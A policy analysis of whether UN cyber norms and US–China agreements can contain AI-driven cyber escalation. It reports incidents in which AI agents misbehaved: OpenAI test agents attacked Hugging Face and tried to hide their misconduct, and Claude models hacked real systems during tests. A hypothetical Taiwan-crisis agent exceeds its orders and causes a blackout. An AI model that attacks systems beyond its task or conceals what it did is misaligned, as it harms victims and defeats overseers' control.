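# Can diplomacy and norms contain AI-driven cyber escalation between major powers?

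## How AI could turn a cyber operation into a wider conflict

Cyber escalation occurs when hostile activity in computer networks increases the intensity or scope of a conflict between states. A government can escalate deliberately, by accident, or because it has misread a rival. The worry goes back to the 1980s. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, recount how the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager accidentally hacks into US nuclear command, inspired Ronald Reagan to order a review of the real system's digital weaknesses. Since 2025, AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction, have come to do much of the work of breaking into networks. The two states best placed to use them, the United States and China, are also military rivals.

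States break into each other's networks mostly to spy, copying emails, designs or personnel files while the network keeps running. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) classed the vast majority of cyber operations as spying. Disruption means making something, such as a port's cargo system or a power station, stop, break or give false readings. Both kinds of operation begin with the same hidden access, so often only the intruder's intentions distinguish them. States also pre-position, which means gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure in peacetime so that they can disrupt it later, as the Chinese-backed group Volt Typhoon appears to have done. A defender who finds an intruder in a power company's network therefore cannot tell from the access alone whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) counts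 this confusion among the ways in which a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack.

Attribution, which means finding out who carried out an operation and on whose orders, often produces only a probability. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which researchers gave 2,025 people choices roughly like those officials face, such as how to retaliate when intelligence indicates with 70% certainty that China attacked the United States.

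Diplomats have two main tools for keeping such operations from escalating. Cyber norms are non-binding rules on how states should behave in computer networks, and UN members have agreed on a set of them. Confidence-building measures are practical steps, such as contact lists or hotlines, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on such a measure for serious AI incidents. Both tools work best when a government knows what its own operators are doing, but a government that uses AI agents may not know what they are doing.

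### What AI agents have done so far

The first large documented case of cyber espionage carried out mostly by AI came to light in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude models to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The AI did 80–90% of the work, making thousands of requests, often several a second. Humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The AI also made mistakes, inventing credentials and presenting public information as secret.

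By the following summer, this way of working had spread. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Israeli firm Dream's account of an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. According to Dream, up to eight agents spent four days mapping 21 systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had carried out an intrusion, but it named no culprit and reported no disruption. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports autonomous operations among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

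In other incidents in 2026, no human picked the victim. Over six days in July, roughly 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported the figure in August. It came from METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the breach, and OpenAI confirmed it. Both the investigators and OpenAI found that models had tried to conceal their misconduct. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

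Claude models also broke into real systems during tests, though on a much smaller scale. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on July 30, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, the model attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. Anthropic at first treated the intrusions as closer to operational failures. In September it added a fourth case of its own and also blamed the models for "biased reasoning" (explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real) and for recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no concealment and no agent pursuing a goal other than its exercise.

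These were tests, and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards of the released versions. No clash between states followed. But the companies had strong reasons to keep their agents inside the exercise and failed to, whereas an intelligence service would deliberately put agents into a rival's networks.

### Where the added risk comes from

AI could reduce the time officials have to stop a cyber operation from escalating. Human intruders work at a pace that human defenders, and the officials above them, can more or less follow. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes emerging AI systems that interact at machine speed, often with limited human oversight. Defenders who face such systems will want automation of their own. If an intrusion runs from first access to damage in minutes, the attacking government has no time to reconsider, and the victim has no time to call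 it. Leaders on both sides may get their first briefing after their systems have acted.

Agents also make operations take less work, so states run more of them. Lee cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which observed hacking groups tied to the Chinese state more than double their attacks once they handed target scouting and malware writing to DeepSeek and similar open models. More operations lead to more accidents. Hypothetically, if one operation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a state that runs 100 a year can expect such an accident about once a century, and a state that runs 10,000 can expect one every year.

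AI also makes attribution harder. Investigators used to treat skill as a clue, since few organisations could mount a sophisticated campaign. Anthropic's investigators now write that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. An agent could also imitate another group's language, working hours and habits with little extra effort. Even if investigators correctly identify whose agent it was, that doesn't establish whether anybody ordered what it did. Csernatoni and Pawlak count 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is nearly ninety agents each, and one person could hardly vouch for all of them.

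An AI agent can find a route to its goal that its operators never considered, which older hacking tools mostly could not do. Malware has often spread further than its makers expected, but it did so by copying itself blindly. An order such as "map this network and stay hidden" leaves the agent to choose which machines to examine and what to change along the way, and its mistakes can look deliberate to outsiders.

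The worst place for such a mistake is a network that serves nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order nuclear use. Some of these systems also carry ordinary military traffic, so an agent looking for conventional secrets could damage the nuclear function by accident. The victim would then see its warning or launch systems fail during a crisis. Acton argues that a state that believes it is about to lose its deterrent comes under pressure to use it first, whether or not the belief is true. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) say that people routinely over-hype cyberwar, but they single out operations against NC3 in a nuclear crisis as a case in which hacking makes war more likely.

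These escalation scenarios are built from plausible steps, and there is little data to test them against. A researcher interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that analogies with Pearl Harbor and 9/11 have drawn attention to worst cases or unlikely events.

### The record of restraint

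The limited data on cyber operations in general suggests that they tend not to escalate. States have hacked one another for decades without going to war over it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, sceptics of cyber escalation correctly attribute this to the limited impact of cyber capabilities and the restraint with which states have used them. In 2019 The Washington Post quoted a study for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, in which Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded that "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." Jensen and Valeriano (2019) also drew on simulations and surveys in *What do we know about cyber escalation?* to argue that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond to a crisis without using military force.

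Public opinion seems to lean the same way. In a survey experiment described in Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had almost 1,100 US citizens, recruited through an online labour market, read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. They varied the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the consequences; Schneider's slides list nine combinations, all attacks on a power plant, with outcomes ranging from economic loss to deaths to nuclear fallout. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear.

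So the means of attack affected people's answers even when the death toll was the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to picture a deadly cyberattack, or may recognize that the attacker is harder to identify and the effects take longer to appear. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of support for retaliation, calls the reason unclear. Even the lowest level of support was high, with two in five respondents willing to bomb another country over a cyberattack. But they were answering an online survey, and a president might decide differently.

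The wargames run by Schneider and colleagues come closer to that situation. Over two years, 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group held an exploit, a cyber weapon that could cut off the rival's ability to launch nuclear weapons. The second learned that the rival held one against them. The third was told both things, and the fourth neither. Every team then planned its response to a limited crisis and to a far graver one, in which the rival had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

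| Group | Nuclear alert, limited crisis | Nuclear use, grave crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the limited crisis, and 9% did in the grave one. Contrary to the common fear, teams that knew their nuclear command was open to attack did not rush to strike first, and many of their players said the weakness made them more careful. Teams escalated out of confidence instead. In the grave crisis, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, often as part of a wider campaign to destroy the rival's nuclear forces, and just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many vulnerable teams also protected their deterrent by delegating launch decisions to lower commanders or automating them.

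Because the teams were split into four groups, 21% is only a handful of teams, and the exact differences between groups deserve little weight. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than any a state is likely to have, which makes the rarity of nuclear use more reassuring.

It is unclear how much of this restraint would survive a switch to agents. The historical record covers operations that people planned, approved and could call off. Kreps and Schneider's respondents read about events described as attacks, not about a blackout that might have been a malfunction. In the wargame, the cyber weapon could fail but never acted on its own, and the teams had no live opponent acting while they talked. The experiments therefore don't test how agents change the connection between what a government orders and what happens. Governments will still want to avoid war, and doubt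 about who did what may slow retaliation as well as misdirect it. But the overconfidence seen in the wargame could easily grow when the exploit is an agent that seems able to get in anywhere, and shorter warning times would make automated launch more tempting.

Evidence is also lacking on how cyber operations affect crises. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calm periods but add to it in tense ones, so their effects in calm periods are a poor guide to their effects in a crisis. According to *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict*, the risk is greatest when operations affect a state's ability to fight, especially once fighting has begun. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that no two nuclear-armed peers have yet used cyber operations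 against each other in a militarised crisis, and concludes that existing research gives no basis for confidence that such operations would be harmless in one.

### A blackout during a Taiwan crisis

American planners rehearse a Taiwan crisis more than any other. On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the agent, which the organisers had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario opened in the summer of 2027 with Taiwan effectively under quarantine. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days, then targeted the logistics software that the American side had left exposed.

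The damage in CSIS's Red Kraken exercise was modest, but it mattered because it came while Washington had to decide whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. Schneider's slides suggest that this doubt is hard to remove, since wargames have produced no evidence that cyber operations work as signals. Red Kraken offers little evidence of how Washington would have responded, because CSIS was testing defences and left escalation for future exercises. Another limit is that the agent in the exercise did what its side wanted.

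In a hypothetical case, the United States and China are in a crisis over Taiwan. Ships are moving, but nobody has fired. Months earlier, one of the two powers sent an AI agent into the other's electricity network with instructions to map it, stay hidden and change nothing. On the fourth night of the crisis, the agent makes a mistake with a piece of control equipment and shuts down part of the grid. Several million people lose power, and so does a port that the targeted country would use to send its forces.

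Within hours the victim's engineers find the intruder and trace it, with fair confidence, to the rival's intelligence service. They cannot tell whether anyone ordered the blackout, because an opening attack, a warning and a malfunction would all look the same. The rival's leaders know they gave no such order, but they need a day to establish what their agent did, and its records may be unreliable. To explain the accident they would have to admit to the spying, and a government that had attacked on purpose would give the same explanation.

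The victim's leaders have until morning to decide how to respond. The United Nations norms determine whether they can say the rival broke a rule it had accepted. Agreements between Washington and Beijing determine whether they can ask what happened and believe the answer. States' pledges on military AI and nuclear launch determine whether a human still has to decide on a military response after the alarm.

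## The United Nations norms on state behaviour in cyberspace

The United Nations has discussed conflict in computer networks since 1998, as information and communications technology (ICT) security. From 2004 the General Assembly assigned this work to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), each with 15 to 25 national experts who could report only by consensus. The first group reached no consensus, but by 2013 a later one had accepted that international law applies to what states do in networks. In 2015 a group of 20, with American, Chinese and Russian members, wrote eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them.

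The next group ended in 2017 without a consensus report. Western experts wanted text on self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict, but Cuba's expert objected that such text would legitimise treating cyberspace as a battlefield. In 2018 the General Assembly split the work between a new GGE, proposed by the United States, and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), sponsored by Russia and open to every state. Both reported by consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The GGE also added guidance on what each norm means.

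A second OEWG held eleven sessions and finished in July 2025 with a final report that outlined a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) calls agreement on a permanent body an achievement in itself, given how many other multilateral processes have fractured. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary on 20–24 July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of the Mechanism's two thematic groups for 7–11 December. One group covers specific security challenges, and the other covers helping states build capacity.

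### What the eleven norms cover

Diplomats refer to the norms by their letters in the 2015 report. In paraphrase, states should:

| Norm | Commitment |
|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to make ICT use more stable and to prevent harmful practices |
| b | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including its context, its consequences and the difficulty of attribution |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs |
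| d | Exchange information and help prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs |
| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| f | Not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to their obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
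| h | Answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, including requests to stop attacks coming from their territory |
| i | Protect supply chains and curb the spread of malicious tools |
| j | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly |
| k | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own for malicious activity abroad |

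Norm f comes closest to forbidding an AI-run attack on a power grid, but it applies only to activity that also breaches international law, and states disagree about when a cyber operation does. Britain, for instance, does not accept that an intrusion can breach a separate rule of sovereignty, while France thinks it can. According to the machine-made transcripts in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Ukraine's delegate restated norm f at the July plenary without the clause about international law, which made the norm sound much stricter.

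The norm's grammar also leaves unclear whether "intentionally" applies only to "damages" or also to "otherwise impairs". If an AI agent shuts down a substation by mistake, its government can say that it intended no damage. A victim could reply that the word applies only to "damages", so a state that "otherwise impairs" a public service breaks the norm whatever it intended.

The UN norms do not cover spying, though a separate 2015 accord between the US and China dealt with the theft of commercial secrets. Nor do the norms mention pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system for later use. Hidden access to a water plant or power grid does not damage or impair it until someone uses that access, so a state could prepare to black out a rival's cities and still comply with the letter of norm f.

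Under norm c, a state that knows someone is using its territory to commit "internationally wrongful acts" in cyberspace should not permit it. Under the 2021 guidance, a state that learns of such activity from its soil should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it, but is not expected to monitor every network within its borders. This works tolerably for a ransomware gang that operates from the same city for months, but an attack that an AI agent completes in an afternoon may be over before anyone notifies the host government. "Internationally wrongful acts" also strictly means breaches of international law for which a state is responsible. The norm therefore probably doesn't cover a company's test agents that escape and attack a foreign firm with no government behind them.

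Norm k protects the teams that governments rely on to diagnose and repair an attack. It is the clearest prohibition of the eleven because it has no clause about international law and no threshold of damage. However, its reference to activity "to harm" those teams implies a purpose. An AI agent ordered to stay hidden might well interfere with the people looking for it, and its operators might never have considered that possibility.

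### The Points of Contact directory

The OEWG's main practical product was a global directory of contacts, which opened in 2024. Each participating state can list a diplomatic contact and a technical one, so a government that finds an intruder can quickly reach the right office in another country. The UN periodically tests whether the contacts respond. Participation is voluntary, and a listed contact has no duty to explain anything.

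The directory is already a point of dispute. In July 2026 Russia's delegate rejected a set of European accusations, arguing in part that the accusers had not used it, according to the United Nations transcript of the threats debate. France replied that it had exhausted the appropriate channels before going public, and Germany said it had complained to Moscow directly. Russia also wants to improve the directory, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information-security association. EU Cyber Direct lists turning the directory into "a functioning crisis-communication tool" among the plausible near-term results of the Global Mechanism, which implies that it isn't one yet.

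### What states said about AI in July 2026

The 2025 final report said little about AI. IISD's summary mentions the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. EU Cyber Direct notes that the OEWG had no mandate to address AI. A year later, South Korea's delegate told the plenary that frontier models had transformed the threat since the report's adoption. Dozens of other delegates said something similar, but they disagreed about what to do.

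China asked for more than any other state. Its delegate said that new models had turned a theoretical danger into a real one, and accused "a certain country" of building AI into offensive cyber strategies and hiring technology companies to take part in military operations. China proposed global standards for testing the risks of large models. In the debate on norms, it also asked for new norms on frontier AI, data security, supply chains and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure proposal appears to cover the theft of key data as well as damage, which would go beyond norm f, but it did not mention hidden access.

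The American statement on threats did not mention AI. The delegate said that the Global Mechanism would succeed by building on existing consensus, "not by searching for gaps that do not exist". Russia's delegate raised AI mainly to complain that big technology companies, including AI developers, had become contractors for Western militaries and intelligence services.

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said in its *EU Statement* (2026) that new AI models were being used to exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix yet exists, "nearly instantly upon their discovery". But the EU's priority was to carry out the existing norms, and it published an account of how its members do so. Switzerland went further and said that AI needed no new norms or confidence-building measures, because the existing ones were not tied to any particular technology. In the same United Nations session,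 Türkiye suggested voluntary safeguards for high-capacity models and a structured way for states to share information about AI incidents.

Switzerland is right about deliberate attacks. If a government orders an agent to wreck a hospital's computers, norm f applies just as it would to a human hacker. The argument is weaker for damage that nobody ordered, since several of the norms depend on what a state knows or intends. EU Cyber Direct likewise warns that AI introduces "forms of autonomy that strain norms written for human-directed conduct". Türkiye's idea of sharing incident reports would at least give governments some evidence of how often agents go wrong.

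### Why new rules are unlikely soon

Any new norm would need every state's agreement. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting, the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, reminded delegates that the Global Mechanism takes all its decisions by consensus. EU Cyber Direct describes this as a de facto veto for every state.

The oldest disagreement is over a binding treaty. Russia and Cuba want one. Cuba's delegate said that voluntary norms leave states dependent on one another's political will. The American delegate called a binding agreement "impossible" while some members were attacking others. Ukraine replied that the UN Charter is binding too, and Russia had breached it anyway. Most of the small states that spoke wanted to put the existing norms into practice first. Tonga, whose health records a ransomware gang encrypted in 2025, said that drafting new language took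 time away from helping states apply what they had already agreed. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying the existing norms and writing new ones, provided there was consensus.

States have also kept many of the people who know most about AI-run attacks out of the plenaries. Objections blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. López consulted the eight objecting states, and none changed its position. Both camps used the rule. Italy complained of Russian objections, while Estonia, with the EU's support, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which it accuses of helping Russian cyber operations. EU Cyber Direct writes that many of the excluded applicants were operators and researchers with direct knowledge of the threats. Their exclusion matters particularly for AI, because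 much of the public evidence about what AI agents have done comes from the companies that built or investigated them.

The thematic groups were supposed to be more flexible, but in July delegations were still arguing over who would choose the topics and whether the groups could hear experts whom states had barred from the plenary. China's delegate insisted that the chair could not simply pick the topics that seemed to have the most support, because that would turn consensus into a kind of vote. The leading candidates were ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure. Either would leave room to discuss AI agents, but the groups can only make recommendations.

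### Whether states have kept the norms

The norms' record began badly in December 2015, when hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, months after the experts had finished their report. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence, and Moscow denied it. Russia had a member in the expert group that wrote norm f. In July 2026 Britain blamed Russian intelligence for a recent failed attack on Poland's energy system that could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter. Russia's delegate dismissed the European accusations as fabricated.

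Volt Typhoon is a harder case for the norms because it may not have broken them. In February 2024 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other American and allied agencies reported that this Chinese state-sponsored group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies said its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war.

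China denies any part in it. Its national computer virus centre first linked the activity to a ransomware gang, then accused American agencies of inventing the story. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which the American side took as an admission and as a warning over Taiwan. If the American account is correct, China gained the ability to do what norm f forbids but had not yet done it. Washington had no clear text in the norm to cite against the intrusions themselves.

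Sven Herpig, a German researcher on cybersecurity policy, has concluded that Beijing tolerates loosely run operations. This would make AI agents more worrying, since a government that doesn't closely supervise its human hackers is unlikely to supervise their software. Several of the norms depend on what a state knowingly did or allowed, so loose supervision also limits their reach by letting a government avoid knowing.

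American conduct is also in dispute. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid. President Trump called the report untrue. In 2025 Chinese police named three alleged NSA employees and accused them of attacking energy, transport and water systems in Heilongjiang province. After American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". At the July plenary Iran's delegate alleged that the United States and Israel had launched more than 100 cyberattacks a day on Iranian infrastructure during their military campaign in February. The American delegate did not deny it and replied, "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing." These claims vary greatly in quality, and some come from governments with strong reasons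 to exaggerate, but the United States can hardly claim to leave other countries' infrastructure alone.

### Do the norms restrain anyone?

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that limits on state behaviour in cyberspace develop through tacit bargaining rather than through negotiated texts. States probe, block and push back, and gradually learn what a rival will tolerate. Because states in connected networks are in constant contact and always have openings to exploit, they think that waiting and threatening to retaliate achieves little. On this account, China's real limits can be seen in Volt Typhoon rather than in a UN text, which records only what Chinese diplomats would sign.

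The theory describes the past two decades fairly well. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because tacit bargaining works only if each side can interpret the other's moves as deliberate choices. When an agent exceeds its orders, the rival draws a false conclusion about what the government wants. Written rules have at least one advantage here, since their terms stay the same when an agent misbehaves.

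Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar raise a different objection, which concerns AI directly. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes autonomous cyber weapons as cheap to build, easy to deny and almost impossible to verify. Arms control has usually depended on counting objects such as missiles, and inspectors can't count copies of a program. Vanuatu's delegate raised the same difficulty at the July plenary, asking what the commitments require in practice and "how do we know they are being met?"

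Defenders of norms reply that critics expect too much too soon. Joseph Nye, in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (2022), pointed out that states took nearly two decades after Hiroshima to reach their first nuclear arms control agreements. He did not expect norms to stop every violation. A state that breaks an accepted rule damages its reputation and makes it easier for others to organise a response. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis, in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), treat a norm as a social process that continues long after states agree on its wording. States build norms through incentives, persuasion and habit, and public accusations contribute to this.

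In July 2026, for example, the EU and Britain responded to Russia by naming the intelligence officers, companies and criminals they held responsible, imposing sanctions on them and citing the norms on territory and infrastructure. They could have done most of this without agreed norms, but they would first have had to argue that the conduct was wrong. Nothing so far suggests that the sanctions changed Russian behaviour.

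The decades of hacking without war described earlier don't settle the argument either. Norms may have contributed to that restraint, but so may fear of retaliation and the modest effects of most operations. The threat of consequences also works best against a government that is deciding whether to attack. It does less to prevent accidents, except by making governments more careful about what they release. They would have to expect blame for whatever their agents do, and the present wording gives them a way to avoid it.

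### The norms and the blackout

In the hypothetical Taiwan crisis, an AI agent ordered to map a rival's electricity network without changing anything cuts off power to several million people and a military port. Its government had broken no UN norm before the outage, because the norms don't cover spying, or pre-positioning, which the intrusion may have been.

The blackout looks like a breach of norm f, and the victim would certainly call it one, but the government that sent the agent could truthfully answer that it had intended no damage. The victim would have a better argument under general international law, which holds a state responsible for what its own organs do even when they exceed their instructions. The same principle ought to cover an intelligence service's software, though no international court has ruled on this. That argument might persuade allies and lawyers over the following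 months, but the victim's leaders need to know by morning whether an attack has begun.

Two other norms are more useful overnight. Under norm b, the victim should weigh the context and the difficulty of attribution before responding, so an official who wants to wait can cite it. Under norm h, the victim could ask the other government to stop activity coming from its territory without first proving who ordered it. If both countries have listed contacts in the directory, an engineer could send that request within minutes. The other side could then quietly shut down its agent without admitting anything. This may be the best outcome the UN framework offers, but it requires a government to act on a rival's request in the middle of a military crisis. The Global Mechanism could do very little, because its plenary meets once a year and the accused state could block any finding against itself.

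## US–China agreements and talks on hacking and AI

The United States and China have also negotiated over hacking directly with each other, in talks where no third country can block a deal. Their first agreement dealt with the theft of trade secrets. American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers copied these secrets and passed them to Chinese companies. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army, and shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015 American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions.

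On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, regular talks between ministers, and a hotline for resolving problems with those requests. The accord did not restrict ordinary spying. Earlier that year the US government had discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. The accord did not forbid another theft of this kind, because it would not give any company an advantage. On attacks against infrastructure, the two leaders only welcomed the UN experts' report.

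### Did the 2015 accord work?

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published the best-known evidence, counts of break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. The monthly total fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The counts include only break-ins that FireEye detected, so they would miss intruders who had learned to hide better. FireEye also thought the remaining operations had become more focused.

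The accord cannot explain the whole decline, which began in mid-2014, about a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye pointed to American indictments, public exposure and changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the military, which put its scattered hacking units under tighter central control, and an anti-corruption drive made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private profit. If so, Xi promised to stop something he already wanted to curb. CrowdStrike, a rival security company, reported that hackers it tied to the Chinese government tried to break into American technology and drug companies from the day after the accord was announced.

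American pressure is harder to dismiss as a cause. The indictments came just before the decline in hacking, and the threat of sanctions came just before the accord, so pressure may have produced both. If so, the accord's terms mattered less than what Beijing expected to happen if it refused them.

The lull in Chinese commercial hacking did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the accord's limits, and the US Trade Representative reported that commercial hacking had become more frequent and more sophisticated. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from technology companies around the world and linked them to China's civilian intelligence service. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from complying with the accord.

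### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to have their governments' experts discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, translated by Geopolitechs, Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. His delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or intelligence services, the bodies that would send an AI agent into a rival's network.

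The two delegations wanted to discuss different things. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese argued that the United Nations should lead on AI governance and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, chiefly the limits on advanced chips. Washington regarded those limits as a security policy and did not intend to trade them for progress on safety. Beijing had little reason to discuss its own misuse of AI with a government that was trying to slow its AI industry. The delegations agreed that AI brought both opportunities and risks.

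The published delegation lists only partly support a later American criticism that the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but it included officials from technical ministries, and policy officials led the American delegation. Better-matched delegations would still have had to resolve or set aside the dispute over chips.

No second round followed, but in Lima that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter article on Chinese AI policy, credits the Geneva meeting with preparing the way for that agreement.

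### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it was meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

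Runaway AI agents, above all the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, gave the US and Chinese governments a subject for talks. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. According to one anonymous source, it had suggested asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue, made a more ambitious proposal independently of the administration. He called for a joint framework to monitor agents' activity in real time (The Next Web, *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*).

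AI labs can detect some attacks by monitoring how customers use models on the labs' own servers, which is how Anthropic caught the espionage campaign of 2025. But many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and an intelligence service can run a copy on its own machines, where the lab can't see what it does. Self-policing by labs would therefore catch careless criminals and a lab's own escaped agents much more often than it would catch a state.

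Bessent proposed a more modest plan to He Lifeng, China's vice premier for economic affairs, in New York on 20 September. The two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how the system would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the talks.

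Within a week Trump and Xi had accepted the idea. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version, in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls it the China–US AI Dialogue and lists it seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages side by side, and their wording is otherwise nearly the same. Both governments committed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet again by or in November, and to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

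Neither government has published what would trigger a warning through the channel, which office would send or receive it, or how soon the other government would have to reply. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at the time that nobody knew which incidents would qualify. The two texts do not require either government to investigate an incident or shut down an agent. The Chinese version adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but does not explain how this memorandum relates to the AI channel.

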